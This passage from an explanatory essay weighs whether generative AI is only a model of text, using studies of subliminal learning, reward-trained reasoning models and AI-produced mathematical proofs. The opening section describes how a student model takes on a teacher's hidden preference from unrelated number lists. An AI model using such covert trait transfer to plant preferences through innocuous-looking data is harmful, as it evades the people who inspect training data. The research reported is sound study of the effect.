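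| Teacher and student had | Pythia: share above all controls | Pythia: median increase | OLMo: share above all controls | OLMo: median increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights and data | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Same starting weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Different starting weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Different starting weights and data | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

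Transfer therefore does not require identical starting weights, contrary to what the early results suggested, but it was far stronger when the two models were the same. The third row is the most important for the learned-distribution reading. Two Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order, but from different random starting weights, transferred much less of the preference than two copies of one model, and the text can't account for that difference. In OLMo, changing either the starting weights or the corpus weakened the transfer considerably, and the starting weights mattered no more than the corpus.

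Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn with the same frequencies as the first numbers in its lists, which removed any pattern in their order. This preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. So at least in Pythia, much of the preference is transmitted through a very simple text statistic, how often each number occurs. The surface reading does not explain why that statistic should make a model prefer elephants. The explanation lies in the student's weights.

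Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every token, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. But these include probabilities for animal names, and removing those from the training signal greatly reduced the effect, so this is a less striking case of learning from unrelated data.

#### Is it an artifact?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to them:

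W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its strength. When Nief and colleagues tried to pass on a preference for wolves, the student model mentioned wolves in 9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 1 percent at rank 2, 50 percent at rank 32 and 10 percent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also largely depended on using the same system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. At rank 32, removing that prompt for the test reduced the share of answers mentioning wolves from 50 to 13 percent.

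Subliminal learning can fairly be called fragile, but "artifact" is too strong, because Tang and colleagues got transfer in Pythia when they fine-tuned all the weights. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen and, more weakly, in Gemma, but found essentially none in Ministral.

This fragility limits how much subliminal learning matters in practice, but it doesn't support the claim that text explains everything. The two student models, one trained at rank 2 and the other at rank 32, were given the same lists of numbers, yet only one developed a preference for wolves.

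## Reasoning trained by reward

The student models that acquired a preference for cats or wolves were still trained to predict the next token of a text. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their work before they answer, go through a late stage of reinforcement learning that instead rewards correct answers, whether or not a person would have written them.

Reasoning models are a good test of whether a learned distribution of text can explain everything generative AI does, because the reward changes the model's behaviour while the pretraining text stays the same.

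### What reward does to probabilities

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, partly so that the model doesn't drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Let π₀(y) be the probability the base model gives to an output y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's outputs and measures how far they have moved. β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible result is

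π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can rewrite the quantity being maximised as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π\*.

Suppose the base model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts, the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.2. Correct solutions then get a weight of 0.01 × e⁵, or about 1.48, and wrong ones keep their weight of 0.99. The probability of a correct solution rises to 1.48/2.47, or 60 percent.

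The formula implies that an output with zero probability stays at zero, so ideal training adds no new outputs. It also preserves the proportions among outputs with the same reward. For example, if algebra and geometry both give correct solutions to a problem, and the base model uses algebra four times as often as geometry, the trained model will too.

A transformer gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so the first of these limits has little direct effect in practice. Whether a correct solution turns up during training matters more, because training can't reward an output the model never produces. A solution with a probability of one in a billion almost certainly won't turn up in 16 attempts.

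Training can also change a model more than the formula implies. The formula treats each question separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so training on easy questions can change its answers to hard ones. Developers can weaken the penalty, leave it out, or periodically replace π₀ with the partly trained model. In the example, a second round of training with the new model as π₀ would raise the probability from 60 to 99.6 percent.

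### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration of this training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They started with a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and gave it no human-written examples of reasoning to imitate. For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program rewarded correct final answers and the required format, and ignored the quality of the reasoning. The training method then compared each reward r with the others in its group:

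A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 solutions are right and format makes no difference, each right one gets a value of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes outputs with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal, so the question has no effect on training.

During training, the model's average score on the AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent. (An earlier version of the work gave the single-attempt score as 71.0 percent, which *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) also reports.) The model's solutions also grew longer, and it checked its work and tried alternative approaches more often.

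The penalty for moving away from the base model was very weak. Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. With a reward of 1, the formula would multiply the weight of a correct solution by e¹⁰⁰⁰. The formula applies only roughly here, because the method rescales rewards, but the penalty can hardly have kept the model close to the base model. The model was probably limited much more by which solutions it found.

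R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single solution. For its successor, R1, the team added a reward for using one language, which made the solutions easier to read but slightly lowered performance. Most people don't change languages halfway through a calculation, so the mixing is a small sign that reward moved the model's writing away from ordinary text.

The scores of 15.6 and 77.9 percent both come from models pretrained on the same text, so that text alone can't explain the difference. The text might still explain the ability to solve the problems, if the base model could already write the solutions and reward training only made them more frequent.

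### One attempt and 256 attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

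1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, it should greatly improve scores when the model gets one attempt but make little difference when it gets hundreds.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of hard mathematics problems fit this prediction.

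| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

With enough attempts, base models usually overtook the trained ones. The pattern was similar in programming and in problems with images, where the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and the base model solved all of those and four more. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

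In these experiments, training by reward did not increase the number of problems a model could solve with many attempts, but distillation did, by fine-tuning the model on new text: solutions written by a stronger model.

Lucky guesses complicate the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Their standard was somewhat generous. In one solution they print as correct, the model gets 1,924 instead of 2,024 for one sum and 805 instead of 905 for another, and the two errors cancel out to give the right answer. Programs that must pass a set of tests are much harder to get right by luck,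 so the programming results are better evidence.

Also, a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts can solve the problem only in a weak sense. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would eventually form a solution given an astronomical number of attempts, but they reasonably reply that a few hundred is a realistic number. Still, a model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who has to hand in one answer, unless they can recognise the right one. The reward explains why the trained model produces the solution reliably, although pretraining on text may have made that solution possible.

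### Problems the starting model never solved

If reward only made existing solutions more frequent, longer training shouldn't help with problems that the starting model never solves. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in 2025 that it sometimes did help. Their method, ProRL, uses prolonged training and periodically resets the reference model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says the clearest gains were on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, where the base model did poorly. But ProRL used a large mixture of problems, so it is hard to tell what the model learned and from which problems.

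Sun and colleagues therefore built their own problems, based on a 2010 game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game, so no web page could contain solutions written in it. In one family of problems, the model had to write a program that accepts every tape containing a certain sequence of colours. Their starting model, a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned to follow instructions, solved none of the 100 test problems, with 128 attempts at each. If the problems were equally hard, its chance of success per attempt was probably below 1 in 4,000.

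Training that rewarded only fully correct programs failed because the model wrote none. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. This helped at first, but fewer than 1 percent of the programs became fully correct. When they switched back to rewarding only fully correct programs, little changed for about 450 more steps, and then the success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 percent. The trained model could solve all the test problems.

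This is strong evidence that reward can take a model well beyond what it could previously do in hundreds of attempts. The starting model knew how to program in general, and its prompt included the rules of the new language. But pretraining text can't explain why the model stayed at zero with one reward and reached near-perfect scores with a sequence of rewards.

#### Combining skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested whether reward can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Each skill was a function that changes a string of letters. If f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, f turns "abc" into "cba", and g then turns "cba" into "ccbbaa". Once a model had learned the separate functions, reinforcement learning taught it to work out combinations it had not seen, including ones with more functions than its training problems had. Next-token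 training on the same data did not have this effect.

Yuan and colleagues think that earlier studies missed such gains because they used tasks the base model could already do fairly well if given many attempts. They also found that rewarding a model for single functions didn't teach it to combine them, and that it had to be rewarded on problems that required combining them.

Other experiments suggest that even this isn't always enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped a model solve longer chains of calculations only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems. Without them, it brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of four string functions. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3 percent, while one first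 trained on examples of combinations started at about 40 percent and rose to about 50.

These results probably differ because some of the models occasionally succeeded at the start and others almost never did. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains why improving at familiar steps can have a large effect. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 95 percent, the model succeeds about 60 percent of the time without having learned any new kind of step.

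During training, a model can start solving new problems while the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made some of them solvable, but as it continued, the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Some of the gains could be luck, since a model with a 0.1 percent chance per attempt fails 256 times in a row more often than not. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), however, a model that works with images never solved mazes with two turns in up to 512 attempts before training, and succeeded about 10 percent of the time afterward.

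Problems that require a new strategy remain much harder. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, reinforcement learning improved scores on separate skills, but scores stayed near zero on most problems that needed a different approach. Sun and colleagues (2025) also found this kind of problem the most difficult. Both studies used fairly short training runs by the standards of large companies, so they are weak evidence about what reward can do at a larger scale.

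### Gains from random rewards

Some improvements from reinforcement learning depend little on whether the model is rewarded for correct answers. Rulin Shao and colleagues showed this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models.

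Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the gain must have come from something already in the model. Qwen often wrote its solutions as computer code, without running it, and these solutions were more accurate than its others. Training made Qwen write code more often. Shao and colleagues attribute this change to a rule in the training method that limits the size of each update and tends to favour outputs that are already probable.

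Memorisation may also have contributed. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave the same model the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

These findings support Yue and colleagues' view for one family of models, Qwen, and one popular benchmark. They also weaken much of the other evidence on both sides, because many of those experiments used Qwen. But random rewards can't explain success in a programming language invented for the test, where even rewarding completely correct solutions didn't work at first.

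### *The Illusion of Thinking*

Researchers also disagree about how well reasoning models reason once they have been trained. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, including several of the people behind GSM-Symbolic, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules:

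- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of coloured checkers by sliding and jumping.
- **River Crossing:** take pairs of people across a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left together.
- **Blocks World:** rearrange stacks of blocks.

On the easiest versions of the puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better at medium difficulty, but both kinds failed completely beyond a certain difficulty. As the puzzles neared that level, reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

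The collapse also came at very different points in different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, and with ten discs it made about 100 correct moves before its first error. Yet it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, this is another case where familiarity with the text affects performance, even after training by reward.

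#### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the test itself had caused some of the failures. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, a full list would need about 330,000 tokens, far more than the models were allowed to write. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that prints the moves, the models could write one. He also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, but the Apple team had counted the models as failing such puzzles.

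Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were impossible, which was a serious mistake in the test. The output limit explains less, because scores on the Tower of Hanoi had already collapsed by ten discs, where the full list of 1,023 moves would fit within the limit. River Crossing with three pairs is short and solvable, so neither objection applies to it. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could do it from memory.

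An all-or-nothing score can also make a small, constant error rate look like a collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.5 percent of the time, it will complete the puzzle 86 percent of the time with five discs, 28 percent with eight, and 0.6 percent with ten. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in addition problems. This effect doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, though.

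#### Later results

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of output length, but the models still struggled at around eight discs. When the researchers used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Output length therefore does not fully explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, while those on River Crossing depended heavily on the choice of puzzles.

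In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues completed a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A program asked several copies of a language model for one move at a time and had them vote on each. The prompt included the strategy, so we can't tell from this result whether the model could have found it. But the result shows that a system can avoid the collapse if software keeps track of the puzzle and catches the occasional error.

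These results show that the reasoning models of 2025 could have a procedure and still fail to carry it out over hundreds of steps. They also make it hard to treat the collapse as proof that the reasoning was an illusion.

### Can imitated reasoning be reasoning?

Floridi and colleagues hold that a model which writes out its steps is reproducing the form of reasoning. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026), Kempt and Lavie agree that models learn to reason by imitating how people think out loud, and that models lack grounding and common sense, but they argue that this still counts as reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, which they say "can, in fact, be purely behavioral". People also learn many ways of reasoning by imitation, and often use them without fully understanding why they work.

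Kempt and Lavie think "stochastic parrot" was a good description of earlier language models but no longer fits. Unlike a parrot, which learns nothing from its own speech, a reasoning model can use a line it has just written to find an error or take the next step. They concede that such reasoning is brittle and that one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

A critic can reject their definition. Kempt and Lavie discuss one such view, from Felin and Holweg, who distinguish computing an output from reasoning about causes. On that view, even a perfect record on mathematics problems wouldn't show that a model reasons, so the dispute is partly about what "reasoning" means.

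Writing out intermediate steps can help a model reach an answer. Kempt and Lavie cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can solve a larger class of problems if they write intermediate steps than if they answer at once. One reason is that a network has a fixed number of layers, and writing a step lets it use the result as input for another pass. Kempt and Lavie also cite an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler tokens worked as well as written reasoning on some tasks, while the model failed without either. In such cases, the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than the content of the steps.

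Reward also makes "imitation" a less accurate description. R1-Zero's training rewarded only the final answer and the format, not steps that resembled a person's. The model had learned the steps people write from its pretraining text, and this training kept the ones that tended to lead to correct answers. A parrot's phrases aren't selected this way. The selection doesn't guarantee that each step is sound, as the cancelling errors in the Qwen solution show.

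### Where the text still matters

Reasoning models still depend heavily on the text they were pretrained on. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model trained by reward from random weights would almost never find a correct solution, because there are so many possible outputs. Pretraining makes sensible attempts likely enough for reward to work. The pretraining text also still affects the model after reward training, since o1 was much worse at decoding unlikely sentences than likely ones.

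But "a model of text" no longer accurately describes what the trained system does. In the example with the formula, suppose the base model's 1 percent was a good estimate of how often people who attempt the problem write a correct solution. After training, the model gives correct solutions a probability of 60 percent, so it solves the problem far more often but is much worse at predicting what people write. The learned-distribution reading explains the 1 percent, and the reward explains most of the increase.

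Whether a model trained by reward is still a model of text depends on what the reward is for. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a method in which a model writes out its reasoning, predicts the next token of a corpus, and receives a reward if the prediction matches. A system trained this way is still a model of text, although it learned by reinforcement. R1-Zero began as a model of text, but its reward was for correct answers, including answers that few people would have written.

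## Mathematical and scientific results absent from the training text

If a model solves a problem that was still open when its training ended, memorised text is a poor explanation, because the model can't recall a proof that nobody had written. Before drawing that conclusion, someone has to check that the solution is correct and that nobody had already published it, and find out how much people, search and proof-checking software contributed.

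### Ten solutions that were already in print

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Bloom objected that GPT-5 had only found existing papers that he had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). The label "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution (Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Forced to Delete “Embarrassing” Tweet Claiming Huge Breakthrough*).

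Checking the proofs for errors wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because a solution can be correct and already published. Finding the papers was useful, especially since mathematicians often use different terms for the same thing, but it isn't evidence that a model can solve a problem nobody has solved.

Better evidence had appeared by January 2026. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems*, the mathematician Terence Tao counted eight Erdős problems on which AI had made meaningful progress by itself, and six on which it had found and extended earlier research. Tao also noted that many of the obscure Erdős problems are fairly straightforward. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, agree that many of the problems AI solved had been forgotten and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Some of these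 problems may have stayed open only because few people had tried them.

### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

To get a harder test, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 problems still open on his site in August 2026. The research organisation Epoch AI made them into a benchmark. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The checker also confirms that the model has proved the original statement and not an easier one.

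Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access or human help, but it can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers from 2022 or earlier. A technique in a solution might therefore come from the library instead of the model's weights.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems.

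| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours however close its finite parts are to needing only two? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Does the number of primes that divide sums of pairs from a set of n numbers grow faster than log n? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
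| 548 | Does a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can forbidding some two-colourable graph produce any rational growth rate from n up to n²? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official score counts only problems 74 and 126. GPT-6 Astra also solved problem 1 during the official run, but at a cost above the limit. (Epoch had underestimated the model's prices, so the attempts ran for longer than intended.)

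Epoch also reports the failures, which companies often don't. GPT-6 Astra made 172 unsuccessful attempts on 56 of the conjectures it never solved. Some of these may have failed because of the format, since a model might find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. Still, GPT-6 Astra could not solve most of these problems under these conditions. More have been solved since. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a large release by OpenAI that month.

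Recall is an unlikely explanation for the five solutions. The latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch tested is June 2026, and nobody knew of a solution to any of the 68 problems until after that. A forgotten paper could still contain one, as happened in 2025, but specialists had studied most of these problems for decades. GPT-6 Astra also solved some of them in more than one way. On a first examination, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among its six disproofs for problem 74, and three among its four proofs for problem 126. A model reciting a forgotten paper would probably give the same argument each time.

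### A proof about friends in a line

Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962. Its solution is short and can be explained using a network of people in which some pairs are friends. A tree is a pattern of friendships that connects everyone in it without forming a loop. Four people can form two kinds of tree, a chain of four or one person with three friends.

The conjecture is that if people have more than k − 2 friends on average, the network contains every tree with k people, ignoring any extra friendships among them. So if the average is above two, both four-person trees must occur. An average of exactly two isn't enough, because the network could consist of separate groups of three mutual friends, which are too small to contain a four-person tree.

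Mathematicians already knew that twice as many friendships would be enough. With that many, one can keep removing people who have at most k − 2 friends left until everyone who remains has at least k − 1. One can then build any tree by adding one person at a time, because there is always an unused friend. This method doesn't work with half as many friendships, but mathematicians had also proved the conjecture in many special cases.

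GPT-6 Astra's proof, which Adamczewski and Bloom outline, counts something else:

1. Line up everyone in the network in every possible order, and count the first person's friends in each line. Everyone comes first equally often, so the average count is the average number of friends in the network.
2. Pick a tree with k people and choose one of them as its root. Go along each line from the front, and stop when the people so far contain the tree with the first person as its root. On average, the first person has at most k − 2 friends among the people before the stopping point.
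3. Suppose the network doesn't contain the tree. Then nobody ever stops, so the second step counts all the first person's friends, and the average number of friends is at most k − 2. If the average is higher than that, the network must contain the tree.

Step 2 is the difficult part. One way to prove it is to work up from smaller trees. For a tree with two people, the first friend completes the tree, so the count before the stopping point is 0, which equals k − 2.

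If the root of a larger tree has several branches, the proof splits the tree at the root into two smaller trees with a and b people. Both include the root, so a + b = k + 1. On average, at most a − 2 friends come before the point where the first small tree is complete, and one more friend may complete it. The proof then moves everyone between the first person and the next part of the line to the end, in reverse order. Different lines give different new lines, so on average at most b − 2 further friends come before the second small tree is complete. The average total is therefore at most (a − 2) + 1 + (b − 2) = k − 2.

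If the root has only one branch, we can remove the root and apply the bound to the remaining tree. Swapping the first person with one of their friends shows that putting the root back adds at most one friend to the average, so the bound also holds for the original tree.

The proof counts the same thing in two ways and works up from smaller cases. Both techniques are standard in this field, and the training text surely contains many examples of them. But in 64 years nobody had published a count that made them work for this conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", but warn that experts may need time to distinguish an important new idea from a new arrangement of old ones.

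### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, so there are far fewer solved problems than manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI didn't publish the problems the model failed to solve, so it is difficult to tell which kinds are still too hard.

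About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). Translating a proof into Lean can take a great deal of work, because Lean's library lacks many results that a human reader would accept without proof. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its argument was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

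The manuscripts without Lean proofs are much less certain. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others, in some cases to repair the proofs.

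Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some of the most famous claims, such as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science, were unconfirmed at release, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The clearest outside acceptance so far is for Erdős problems. Epoch lists many of the release's results on these problems as solutions and links to their Lean proofs.

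A Lean proof shows that a statement follows from the axioms. It doesn't show that the result is new or important, or who had the idea. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports OpenAI's claim that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. But Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI didn't release the prompts. A prompt that hints at the right technique would make a solution much less impressive, even if the proof is correct. Sutherland says people should treat OpenAI's claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

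Some of the questions may also be new. According to Infobae, several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, proposed some of them, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when asked. If the mathematicians are right, the release would also be evidence about the model's ability to choose problems, which the Erdős benchmark doesn't test.

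### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether their solutions always remain well behaved or can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page solution to the problem. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to produce it, and that formalisation and checking took another 17 hours. Unlike most of the October results, this one came from a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computation.

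Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have learned little from it, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result is probably right, but the Lean check doesn't establish that every step in the 166 pages is correct.

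It is less clear how much of the solution was new. Mathematicians had been getting closer to a solution for years. Two of them, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Buckmaster has also said that mathematicians may have unknowingly given AI models useful information, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*. Outsiders can't rule this out without a public record of what the model received. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore weaker evidence of independent discovery than Epoch's results, although the problem is more famous.

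In late October, OpenAI claimed three more major results. It released proofs that the Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension and that the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the limits of algorithms, is false. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that both proofs had Lean versions but still needed independent review. OpenAI withheld the third proof, 1,147 pages on the existence of Yang–Mills theory, while a committee of five physicists examined it.

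### Unpublished findings in a prompt

The same problem could arise in other sciences. Suppose some biologists describe their unpublished work on an enzyme to a chatbot, which then correctly proposes what the enzyme does.

A search of the training text could then mislead readers about who made the discovery. The biologists' findings might be missing from that text but have reached the model through the prompt. The model might also have added a useful step of its own. To determine what it contributed, one would need to compare what the biologists shared with what the model produced, and check what other data the model had. Neither a proof check in Lean nor a laboratory experiment confirming the enzyme's function would show who discovered it.

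### Remix or discovery

Bender, who holds that chatbots only manipulate linguistic form, could describe the proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture as a remix in which the model combined techniques that people had written about and readers supplied the meaning. One could also call it a discovery, because the training text contained the techniques but no proof of the conjecture. These descriptions are compatible, and both also fit many human proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas in a new way.

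It is harder to explain, on the surface reading, how the system found a combination that worked. In the original description, a stochastic parrot stitches pieces together "haphazardly", and checking haphazard attempts can't produce proofs in any reasonable time. Lean rejects invalid steps, but many valid steps don't lead to a proof. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and only one of the ten valid options at each step leads to it. Random choices would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, while a system that picks the right option 99 percent of the time would succeed in 37 percent of attempts. Real proofs can be reached by more than one route, but the model still has to be good at choosing the next step.

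Word patterns from the literature are a poor guide to those choices, and a system that followed them would have favoured the wrong answer to some problems. In problem 74, Erdős and his co-authors suspected that the graphs they described existed, but GPT-6 Astra proved that they don't. In problem 1, it disproved a conjecture that Erdős had called "perhaps my first serious problem".

The learned-distribution reading explains new results much better. Mathematicians wrote the proofs in the training text, and they sometimes solve open problems by adapting old techniques. A model that approximates how they work should occasionally do so too. This reading doesn't by itself explain how often the whole system succeeds. Training by reward can make correct solutions more likely than they are in human writing, and a long search with a checker gives the system many chances to discard its mistakes. In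 Epoch's experiments, GPT-6 Astra went from two solved problems to five with more attempts and larger budgets, although its pretraining text stayed the same.
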